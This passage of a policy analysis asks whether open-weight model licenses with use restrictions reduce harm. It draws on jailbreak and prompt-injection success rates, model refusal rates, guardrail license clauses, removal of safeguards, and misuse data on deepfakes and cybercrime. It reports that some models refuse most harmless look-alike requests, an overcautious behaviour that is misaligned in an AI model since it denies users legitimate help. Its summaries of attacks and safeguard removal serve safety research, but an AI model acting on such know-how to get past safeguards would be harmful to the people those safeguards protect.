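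*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families and ranked them by how often attacks succeeded, using the most effective of several attack types for each model and dataset. The safest families were gpt-oss, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3. The least safe were Seed-OSS, older Mistral models, and smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Apache-licensed models were among both the safest and the least safe.

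Li and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B was safer than three models released about a year later: Seed-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu. The first two have permissive licenses, so people who switched from Llama to either one might well have ended up with weaker safeguards. Li and colleagues work at Huawei, which makes openPangu, so they had no obvious reason to make that model look bad.

Their high ranking for Gemma 3 conflicts with its poor jailbreak score in Deniz and colleagues' results. The two studies used different attacks, and a model can resist one kind and fail against another. Deniz and colleagues found that the gap between a model's best and worst jailbreak categories averaged 47 points. A single test is therefore weak evidence of how well safeguarded a model is, and even weaker evidence about other models under the same license.

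Other studies are just as mixed:

- In *LJ-Bench* (2026), which covers requests related to US crimes, the open models that best resisted jailbreaks were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2B. Both have restrictive licenses, which fits the displacement argument.
- In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a test of 12 models working as agents, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate of successful attacks, above 70 percent.
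- In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language test, the Apache-licensed Qwen3.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek V3.2, which has the MIT license, or Kimi K2.5, which has a modified MIT license.

The difference between open and closed models is also less consistent than CAISI's DeepSeek results suggest. *SciHazard* (2026) found that closed models refused an average of 58.2 percent of dangerous scientific questions, while open models refused 44.0 percent. When models answered, the two groups' answers were about equally harmful. Models within each group varied so much that the researchers called openness a poor predictor of safety.

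Deniz and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of *r* if we assume that harm is proportional to the share of jailbreaks that succeed. Consider two moves from a restrictively licensed model to a permissively licensed one. Moving from Llama 3.3 to gpt-oss-120b would lower that share from about 52 percent to 8 percent, for an *r* of about 0.16. Moving from Gemma 2 to DeepSeek-R1-0528 would raise it from 33 to 48 percent, for an *r* of about 1.5. In the earlier worked example, harm increased only if *r* was above 1.2, so the first move would reduce harm and the second would increase it.

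### Different safeguards under similar licenses

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows that a developer can use a permissive license and still test a model carefully. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, OpenAI adapted a version of gpt-oss for misuse in biology and cybersecurity to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. The company concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" risk threshold in its safety framework, and it had outside experts review the method.

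Z.ai published much less evidence about GLM-5.2 than was available about gpt-oss at its release, even though both models probably have permissive licenses. CAISI found no results from Z.ai on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, but Z.ai may have done tests that it didn't publish.

Careful testing didn't make gpt-oss safe in every setting. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests agents, found that attackers succeeded 70.0 percent of the time when they gave gpt-oss-120b harmful instructions directly, and 32.8 percent of the time when they planted instructions in the material it was working with. The researchers rated it substantially weaker than all the closed models they tested. A company that switched to gpt-oss for an email assistant might face a hijacking risk that isn't reflected in the model's excellent jailbreak scores.

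Strong refusals can also drive users away. In Deniz and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b answered only about 15 percent of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 95 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. A nurse with a question about overdoses, for example, might give up on gpt-oss despite its permissive license. Users who switch because of refusals will probably choose a model that refuses less. This is closer to what the displacement argument predicts, except that the safeguard caused the switch rather than the license.

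Gemma allows a comparison within one developer, because Google dropped its use restrictions with Gemma 4. The jailbreak score of the largest version Deniz and colleagues tested fell from 67.0 for Gemma 2 to 48.0 for Gemma 3, which kept a restrictive license, then rose to 73.6 for Gemma 4.

The smaller models changed less. Two small Gemma 4 models scored 52.9 and 45.6 on jailbreaks, compared with 49.2 and 53.5 for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. The larger Gemma 4 model also refused more harmless requests than its predecessor, so some of its improvement may come from being more cautious overall.

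The Apache license itself probably didn't make Gemma 4 safer. Google trained a new model, and other developers' models also improved over the same period. Li and colleagues report that attacks on a December 2025 Mistral model succeeded 40.2 percent less often than on an older one, and both have Apache licenses. But the Gemma results are evidence against the idea that developers who drop use restrictions also neglect safety training. Someone who avoided Gemma 3 because of its terms and later adopted the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 would have a better-protected model.

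### Models with their refusals removed

These scores all describe models as their developers released them. UK AISI warns that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, and CAISI accordingly treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easy a model is to misuse. Versions with refusals removed circulate for many model families, both permissively and restrictively licensed.

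It isn't clear whether a model's license affects how many of its derivatives have had their refusals removed. A simple count would be higher for popular model families, which have more derivatives of every kind. A better measure would be the share of each family's derivatives with refusals removed, adjusted for the model's age and size. Researchers would have to check each derivative's parent model, because many derivatives have the wrong license label. Meta's notice to Heretic shows that a license can affect what one group distributes, but not that it reduces the total number of these derivatives.

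A model's original refusal scores hardly matter for someone who uses an altered version. If they could get an altered version of either model, *r* would depend mainly on which model was more capable. Differences in refusals matter more for people who misuse a model casually and give up when it refuses.

### Licenses that require guardrails

Some developers try to protect safeguards by making them a condition of use in their licenses. NVIDIA added such a clause to its Open Model License and later abandoned it for many new models.

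The 2024 version of NVIDIA's model license (NVIDIA, 2024) ended a user's rights if they sued over copyright or patents in the model, but the same paragraph had no condition about safety. By April 2025, NVIDIA had added a condition that automatically ended the license of any user who bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model. A later version allowed this if the user put in place "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case".

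The exception makes the clause more practical. Suppose a hospital software company wants a model to discuss lethal drug doses with doctors, but the model is trained to refuse. Under the April 2025 terms, the company could lose its license for weakening those refusals, but under the later terms it could replace them with a filter that checks whether the user is a doctor. The company's lawyers would still have to decide what counts as "substantially similar", and that kind of uncertainty slows adoption.

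The clause links the license to the safeguards more directly than a ban on harmful uses does, because a user can break the clause without harming anyone. But it is no easier to enforce on a private copy than the ban is.

NVIDIA began dropping the clause in early 2026. A Reddit post by __JockY__ compared the old and new licenses for Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of language models, and listed the freedom to modify guardrails among the changes. A news digest, *NVIDIA Updates Nemotron 3 122B License, Removes Deployment Restrictions*, said the old limits had made the model unattractive for many uses. Both reflect the views of hobbyists who run models on their own hardware, so they are weak evidence of how many people the clause deterred. In April, NVIDIA then introduced a broader agreement that it described as permissive (NVIDIA, 2026).

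On May 28, NVIDIA announced that future models in four families, including Nemotron, would use OpenMDW, a permissive Linux Foundation license that covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data together. A post on the OpenMDW site, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), counted 48 groups of models under the license by the end of August, 30 of them from NVIDIA. It also says that older models in the four families didn't automatically move to OpenMDW. Someone using an older Nemotron model may therefore still have to keep its guardrails or replace them.

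NVIDIA's change is one of the clearest cases in which a looser license removed a duty to preserve safeguards, but it doesn't show that the new models have weaker safeguards. Researchers could test this by running the same safety tests on similar Nemotron models from before and after the change. They could also check whether people removed refusals from a larger share of the newer models' derivatives. If both results stayed about the same, the guardrail clause probably had little effect.

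### From a hosted service to a private copy

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for layering safeguards, such as a host's monitoring on top of a model's refusals, so that one may stop an attack that gets past another. But the report also cites tests in which skilled attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half the time. A host that notices the early attempts can close the attacker's account before the tenth.

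A private copy of a model lacks the host's safeguards, and UK AISI notes that a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. In the safeguard tests for its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI used the closed American models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without adding any filters, as a private user might. The gap in the results therefore reflects both safety training and hosting. CAISI cautions that the Chinese models might have performed differently through their developers' services or other hosts.

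Some evidence suggests that how well a model is safeguarded depends heavily on who hosts it. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, tested Kimi K3 in two configurations and reports that the provider's filter changed some safety estimates several-fold. Two people using Kimi K3 under the same license could therefore have very different levels of protection.

Whether this supports the displacement argument depends on which switches a license causes. Someone who leaves one privately run model for another because of the license has no filters or monitoring with either. Only the difference between the models matters, and the new one may be more or less safeguarded. Lisk's findings on price changes suggest that many people who leave an open-weight model choose another open-weight model. Those who choose a closed service instead, perhaps because they want a contract, gain monitoring.

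A license could cause a larger loss of safeguards if it led hosts to drop a model and their customers then ran it themselves. Kimi K3's license allows customers to do this because it exempts internal use from its revenue clause. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few customers could afford the hardware. Most would probably switch to another hosted model, with whatever filters its provider uses.

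The largest loss of safeguards comes when someone switches from a closed, monitored service to a model on their own computer. An open-weight model's restrictive license is unlikely to cause that switch, because the person wasn't using that model before. They are more likely to leave because the service refused their requests, banned their account or cost too much. A restrictive license on the new model might discourage a cautious company from switching, but it would do little to stop someone whose account had been closed for fraud.

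## Whether use restrictions reduce harmful use

The last premise of the displacement argument is that use restrictions prevent little harm. We can test this by looking at which models people choose for harmful purposes. If many choose models whose licenses forbid those purposes, the restrictions can't be deterring people much. The best evidence concerns sexual images of real people, because software can often estimate which model made an image. There is much less evidence on cybercrime and fraud.

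### Sexual images of real people

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. Over 41 days in early 2026, they collected 80,366 posts and identified 15,902 AI-generated sexual images and 8,203 videos. They used commercial software to estimate which model had made each video and fully generated image. They left out photographs in which AI had only removed the person's clothes, because the software often wrongly classifies these as real.

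The table shows the leading models, with the licenses of their main downloadable versions added.

| Type | Model | Share | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Stable Diffusion family | 42.4% | Mostly RAIL |
| Images | Flux | 15.3% | Non-commercial (FLUX.1-dev) or Apache 2.0 (FLUX.1-schnell) |
| Videos | Wan (Alibaba) | 66.5% | Apache 2.0 |
| Videos | Hunyuan (Tencent) | 7.3% | Tencent's own license, with use restrictions |

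Stable Diffusion's RAIL license forbids harassment and illegal uses, yet people on the board used it more than any other image model. They could have avoided those clauses by using the Apache-licensed FLUX.1-schnell. Convenience seems to explain their choice better than license terms do. SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, accounted for 36.4 percent of the images of celebrities but 18.2 percent of other images. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many SDXL add-ons that people have made for particular celebrities.

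In the video results, the Apache-licensed model, Wan, is far ahead of the restricted one, which looks more like displacement. But Wan could have the same lead among people who make harmless videos, in which case abusers didn't choose it for its license. We would need to compare them with ordinary users to tell. It would also be odd if people on this board cared about license terms for videos when they evidently don't for images.

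The stricter license didn't come with stronger safeguards here either. Wan has the looser license, but its developers reported filtering inappropriate material out of its training data, while earlier tests found that Stable Diffusion could produce sexual images from simple requests. Wan therefore had more protection in this respect, though people can undo it by fine-tuning the model.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) compared harmful and harmless uses of the same image models by reviewing the names and descriptions of 15,349 modified versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Hugging Face and Civitai. About 29 percent of the Flux versions were designed to imitate real people, compared with 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion versions. To explain the difference, they point to Flux's better image quality and cheaper customization. Since most people who modify Flux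 use the non-commercial version, a permissive license is unlikely to explain the higher rate.

The largest census, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), covers a broader range of material. It found, across eight sites, 23,947 image models whose makers advertised uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. About three quarters were for sexual or nude images, and 935 were for imitating real people. Of the 22,135 that named their base model, 79 percent came from early Stable Diffusion versions or from Illustrious and Pony, two model families built on SDXL, which also has a RAIL license.

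That percentage shows that use restrictions haven't kept people from building a very large collection of such models on restrictively licensed base models. It isn't a rate of license violations, because RAIL licenses don't generally forbid sexual images of fictional adults and the census counts copies of a model on different sites separately.

All these figures exclude people who read the license and gave up on misusing the model. The clauses may have deterred some people, but Stable Diffusion remained the leading choice for misuse.

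### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. In 2025, it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). It identified 3,443 videos, up from 13 the year before.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that those counts depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. They therefore don't measure how much of this material exists. The foundation also notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025.

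The charity describes open models as "the tool of choice" for offenders, though it doesn't break its counts down by model or license. People can run open models privately, without moderation. Some offender forums ban members who try to use cloud-based models, because they fear the company running the model could identify them.

These offenders evidently respond to the risk of being caught. A license clause doesn't create that risk for someone using a private copy, so it wouldn't change their reason for preferring open models. In February 2025, the UK government announced a new offense of making, possessing or supplying a model designed to produce this material. Unlike a license, such a law applies to people who never agreed to any terms.

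### Cybercrime, fraud and influence operations

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to a company's model without the company's permission.

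The agency's phrase covers open models under any license, so it doesn't show whether attackers prefer permissively licensed ones. But the words "cheap" and "capable" suggest that attackers care about price and ability, and a use restriction changes neither for a model that someone runs privately. Customers of illegal resellers already use models without the provider's permission, so they probably wouldn't mind breaking a use restriction too.

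Similarly, the hacking software was designed for authorized security tests, but attackers used it anyway. The agency added that the tools gave attackers no new abilities and that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. The main change was faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks.

There is even less evidence on fraud and influence operations. Wang and colleagues found only 58 models advertised for spam and deception and 20 for political misinformation. Such uses may still be common. A general-purpose model can write a convincing scam email without modification, so a fraudster has little need for a specialized model and even less reason to advertise one.

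Known fraud cases often involve closed models, but a scam run on a private copy of an open-weight model wouldn't appear in any company's report. Published cases therefore don't show that fraudsters prefer closed models, or that license terms have kept them away from open ones.

### Whether a clause deters users

A use restriction might deter a company from building or hosting a harmful service, or give a platform grounds to remove a model, even if it doesn't change the mind of the person who wants to cause harm. The evidence for each of these effects is different.

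A use restriction by itself appears to have little effect on deliberate abusers. Even the threat of legal trouble may change how people distribute a model without stopping them. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make non-consensual sexual images, quotes a 4chan user who said that a well-regarded model maker shared files only through a less traceable channel "because he is American". If the user was right, legal risk made the maker more careful, but he kept supplying models.

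A clause might have more influence on someone who hasn't thought of their plans as harmful. A person making a joke image of a colleague might reconsider after reading that the license forbids harassment. A hosting site could test this by prominently showing the main prohibitions to a random half of the people downloading a model, then comparing what the two groups publish. This test would miss private images, but it would measure how people respond to the clause itself.

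### Whether a clause deters companies

Many people who want abusive images can't make them without help. On the 4chan board, they post a photograph and wait for someone who can make the image. Others use websites that generate the images for them, and Cui and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found prices as low as $0.06 per image. If a license could keep companies from running such sites, it would affect many people who will never download a model.

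But a company whose business depends on non-consensual images has already accepted serious legal risks. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering online access to 3,930 of the models in their census, and 1,102 GitHub projects that used such models. Those projects ranged from research tools to sexual chat programs. Use restrictions didn't deter all of these developers, though the counts don't measure how many others were deterred.

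Ordinary companies are more likely to follow a use restriction. A firm that wants to sell crime prediction software to the police, for example, would reject BLOOM, whose license forbids that use. If the firm then builds the same product on an Apache-licensed model of similar quality, the harm is about the same as if it had used BLOOM. The restriction prevents harm only if the firm drops the product, can't find a good alternative model, or ends up using a safer one.

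Companies may be the users most likely to be deterred from harmful use and also the most likely to switch to a less safeguarded model, because they read the license terms and can usually afford to switch.

A clause could also lead a company to change its product while continuing to use the model. The developer of a general image app might worry about breaching a ban on harassment and add a filter that blocks nude images of real people. Its users would then cause less harm even if none of them had read the license. This would count toward *c* in the formula, the reduction in harm among people who stay, so a study that counted only users who left would not measure it.

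### Whether removing models from a site works

Platforms can use a license clause to justify removing a model, although most already have their own rules. A clause may achieve little by itself. Stable Diffusion's license had forbidden harassment since 2022, but Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads. Not all of these models were for sexual images, and about 15 percent were tagged "sexy". Civitai banned models of real people only in May 2025, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment companies.

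Civitai had also tightened its content rules a month earlier, on April 23. Wang and colleagues found that many of its models appeared the next day on an archive site that publishes no content rules. Entries added to the archive that day made up nearly half of the models in their census that dated from that April.

The archive is an aggregator that collects descriptions and links from other sites, so a burst of entries on a single day probably means that someone copied a large part of Civitai's catalog. The researchers call this a migration, but it doesn't show that the people who made or used the models moved there. New uploads to Civitai also barely changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. Both figures probably leave out models that Civitai had deleted before the researchers searched, so the true number of uploads may have been higher.

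The later ban on real-person models had a clearer response, as people copied those models to Hugging Face in large numbers. *It Takes a Forum* also found a brief rise in the sharing of models and other resources on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggests that the ban may have displaced some activity there. The rise came two months after the ban, so something else could have caused it.

By early 2026, deleting sexually explicit models had done little to keep them from people on 4chan who wanted them. Cui and colleagues found that users there shared nearly all their models of this kind through a single archive. At least 63 percent of the models on it had been deleted from their original site but could still be downloaded. People tend to share links that work, so this figure doesn't measure how often deleted models survive in general. In Wang and colleagues' much broader census, about 12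 percent of the models were still accessible after their original platform banned them.

Removing specialized models also leaves general-purpose models available. Wang and colleagues used another AI model to rate the harmfulness of images on a scale from 1 to 5. General-purpose models averaged 3.07 on harmful requests, and specialized models averaged 3.42 on the kinds of harm they advertised. Most of the ability to make harmful images therefore seems to come from the original general-purpose model, although imitating a particular person often requires an add-on or a photograph.

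Some evidence suggests that platform rules can work when a site enforces them. At the end of 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic images of children, which the site strictly prohibited. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse material. The later census by Wang and colleagues includes 1,105 models in a category for minors in sexual contexts, but the census covers eight sites, and the category doesn't appear to be limited to photorealistic images.

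Rules on consent might also explain a difference between sites. Of the popular Stable Diffusion and Flux versions that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, about 4 percent on Hugging Face imitated real people, compared with 18 percent on Civitai. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown, while Civitai then allowed models of real people if their sample images weren't sexual. But Civitai also attracts more image hobbyists, and Hugging Face's figure may have been low because people could post these models more easily elsewhere. Hugging Face's stricter rule didn't stop Civitai's users from moving their models there later.

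### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Direct studies of how licenses affect harm are lacking, but researchers have measured how people respond to stronger restrictions. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted until late April and let economists compare Italian users with people in similar countries who still had access.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. Their difference-in-differences study compared the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the four after it.

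The ban had no significant effect on overall output. On a normal day, about 23 percent of users did some productive work on GitHub. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1. A loss of more than about 4 percent of normal activity is therefore unlikely by this measure. Less experienced users became slightly more productive, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. Users as a whole closed somewhat fewer issues (reports of bugs or other tasks).

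This paper supersedes Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, an earlier version that reported a more dramatic result. It found that the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half for two business days among users who listed an employer or other organization. The newer version uses a much larger sample and different measures of output.

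*Beyond Code* (2025), however, estimates that productivity among Italian users fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the ban. It also notes that the true effect on people who lost access could be larger, because the estimate may include users who got around the ban. For example, if the ban reduces the output of blocked users by 12 percent but a quarter of users get around it and work as usual, the average fall is only 9 percent. A study of licenses would have the same problem if many people ignored the terms.

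Many Italians looked for ways around the block, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which can make someone in Italy appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, Google search interest in VPNs in Italy was 52 points higher on a 100-point index than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated it would have been without the ban. The average increase for the week was about 21 points.

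People who search for a VPN don't necessarily use one, so the study also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's harder-to-block "bridges" was about 9 percent higher that week than it would otherwise have been. Use of ordinary Tor connections didn't change significantly. Neither VPN searches nor Tor use shows how many people reached ChatGPT, but together they suggest that some users quickly regained access.

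These users were trying to reach the same product, so they are closer to people who ignore a license and keep using the model than to people who switch to an alternative because of one. The study also measures the work of programmers, most of whom presumably had harmless purposes. It shows how quickly people can adapt to a restriction, but not whether the restriction reduced misuse.

### Two communities that left Reddit

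In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two communities that Reddit restricted because of their members' behavior. In November 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed women and society for their lack of relationships. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Both communities moved to their own websites.

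The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one trend line to the period before and another to the period after, then measured the jump between them. They excluded the 15 days on either side of each move, when activity was unusually erratic.

| Change after the move | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Daily posts | down 55% | down 73% |
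| Daily active users | down 65% | down 116% |
| Daily newcomers | down 30% | down 150% |
| Share of toxic posts, among those on the group's favorite targets | up 42% | no significant change |

Each percentage is the size of the jump relative to the average before the move. A fall can exceed 100 percent because the Incels forum had been growing quickly and was well above its earlier average by the time of the ban.

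The people who moved posted more often than the average member had on Reddit, but they had already been unusually active before the move. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 members of The_Donald by username and found that they typically posted about 43 percent less on the new site than they had on Reddit. The 286 matched members of Incels posted about 31 percent less.

Critics of bans worry about the kind of harm seen on The_Donald's new site, where Google's toxicity-scoring software rated a larger share of posts about the group's opponents as severely toxic. But there were far fewer posts than before the move. Even if toxicity had risen by 42 percent across the whole site, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about 36 percent, since 0.45 × 1.42 is 0.64. This is the same calculation as *sr* in the formula for harm.

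That estimate applies only to the time around the move. Posting on The_Donald's site later rose, perhaps because of the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. When the researchers left out the period after the killing, they found no sign of a recovery. They also looked only at the successor sites, so they would have missed any hostility that members took elsewhere. Even with fewer posts, the danger may not fall if the remaining members become more extreme.

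### Why a license is weaker than a ban

To get around these restrictions, Italians had to find and set up a VPN, and Reddit users had to learn about a new website and create an account. But someone who uses an open-weight model for something its license forbids usually doesn't have to do anything extra, except perhaps click a button to accept the terms.

A license is therefore probably less likely than either kind of ban to make a private user give up. But a company with lawyers might obey a license as strictly as it would a ban.

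The two cases also had different results, partly because a forum becomes less useful to its remaining members if half of them don't follow it to a new address. A model file works just as well if nobody else uses it, so private model use is more like the use of ChatGPT in Italy, where people regained all the benefits as soon as they reached the service.

Communities that share models are more like the Reddit forums. Newcomers need working links, add-ons, and people who can answer questions or fulfill requests. A platform could make these harder to find by removing models and banning their uploaders. The supply is concentrated enough for this to matter. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai, while about half of the uploaders had shared only one. A license clause could be more useful as grounds for these removals and bans than as a warning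 to users.

### What small obstacles can prevent

People who favor use restrictions can argue that even a small obstacle reduces misuse, because many people misuse a model on impulse and would give up if it took an hour of work. The fall in newcomers after both Reddit moves fits this view, since people who might have come across the old forums by chance were less likely to find the new sites.

The recent history of sexual deepfakes fits it too. Relatively few people could make them when doing so required considerable skill. On the 4chan board, where people can request an image from a single photograph, about 56 percent of the images and videos showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with about 5 percent in earlier studies. Easier tools probably explain part of the difference, but the figures aren't directly comparable because one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only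 celebrities as targets.

Stopping casual misuse could protect many people even if it barely reduced the number of images. Suppose 90 casual users each make two images of a different person they know, and ten prolific users each make 100 images of the same 20 celebrities. If a small obstacle stops half of the casual users and none of the prolific ones, the number of images falls by 8 percent, from 1,180 to 1,090, while the number of people depicted falls by 41 percent, from 110 to 65.

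Strong evidence also supports the opposing view that determined users lose nothing. They keep private copies, archive models before a site can delete them, and choose tools that nobody can monitor. Skilled users on 4chan also regularly make images for people who can't, and the most prolific producer that Cui and colleagues identified there had posted 780 images and videos. In the example, a casual user who gave up could ask one of the ten prolific users for help. A measure that stops only casual users from making images themselves will prevent much less harm if others will make the images for them.
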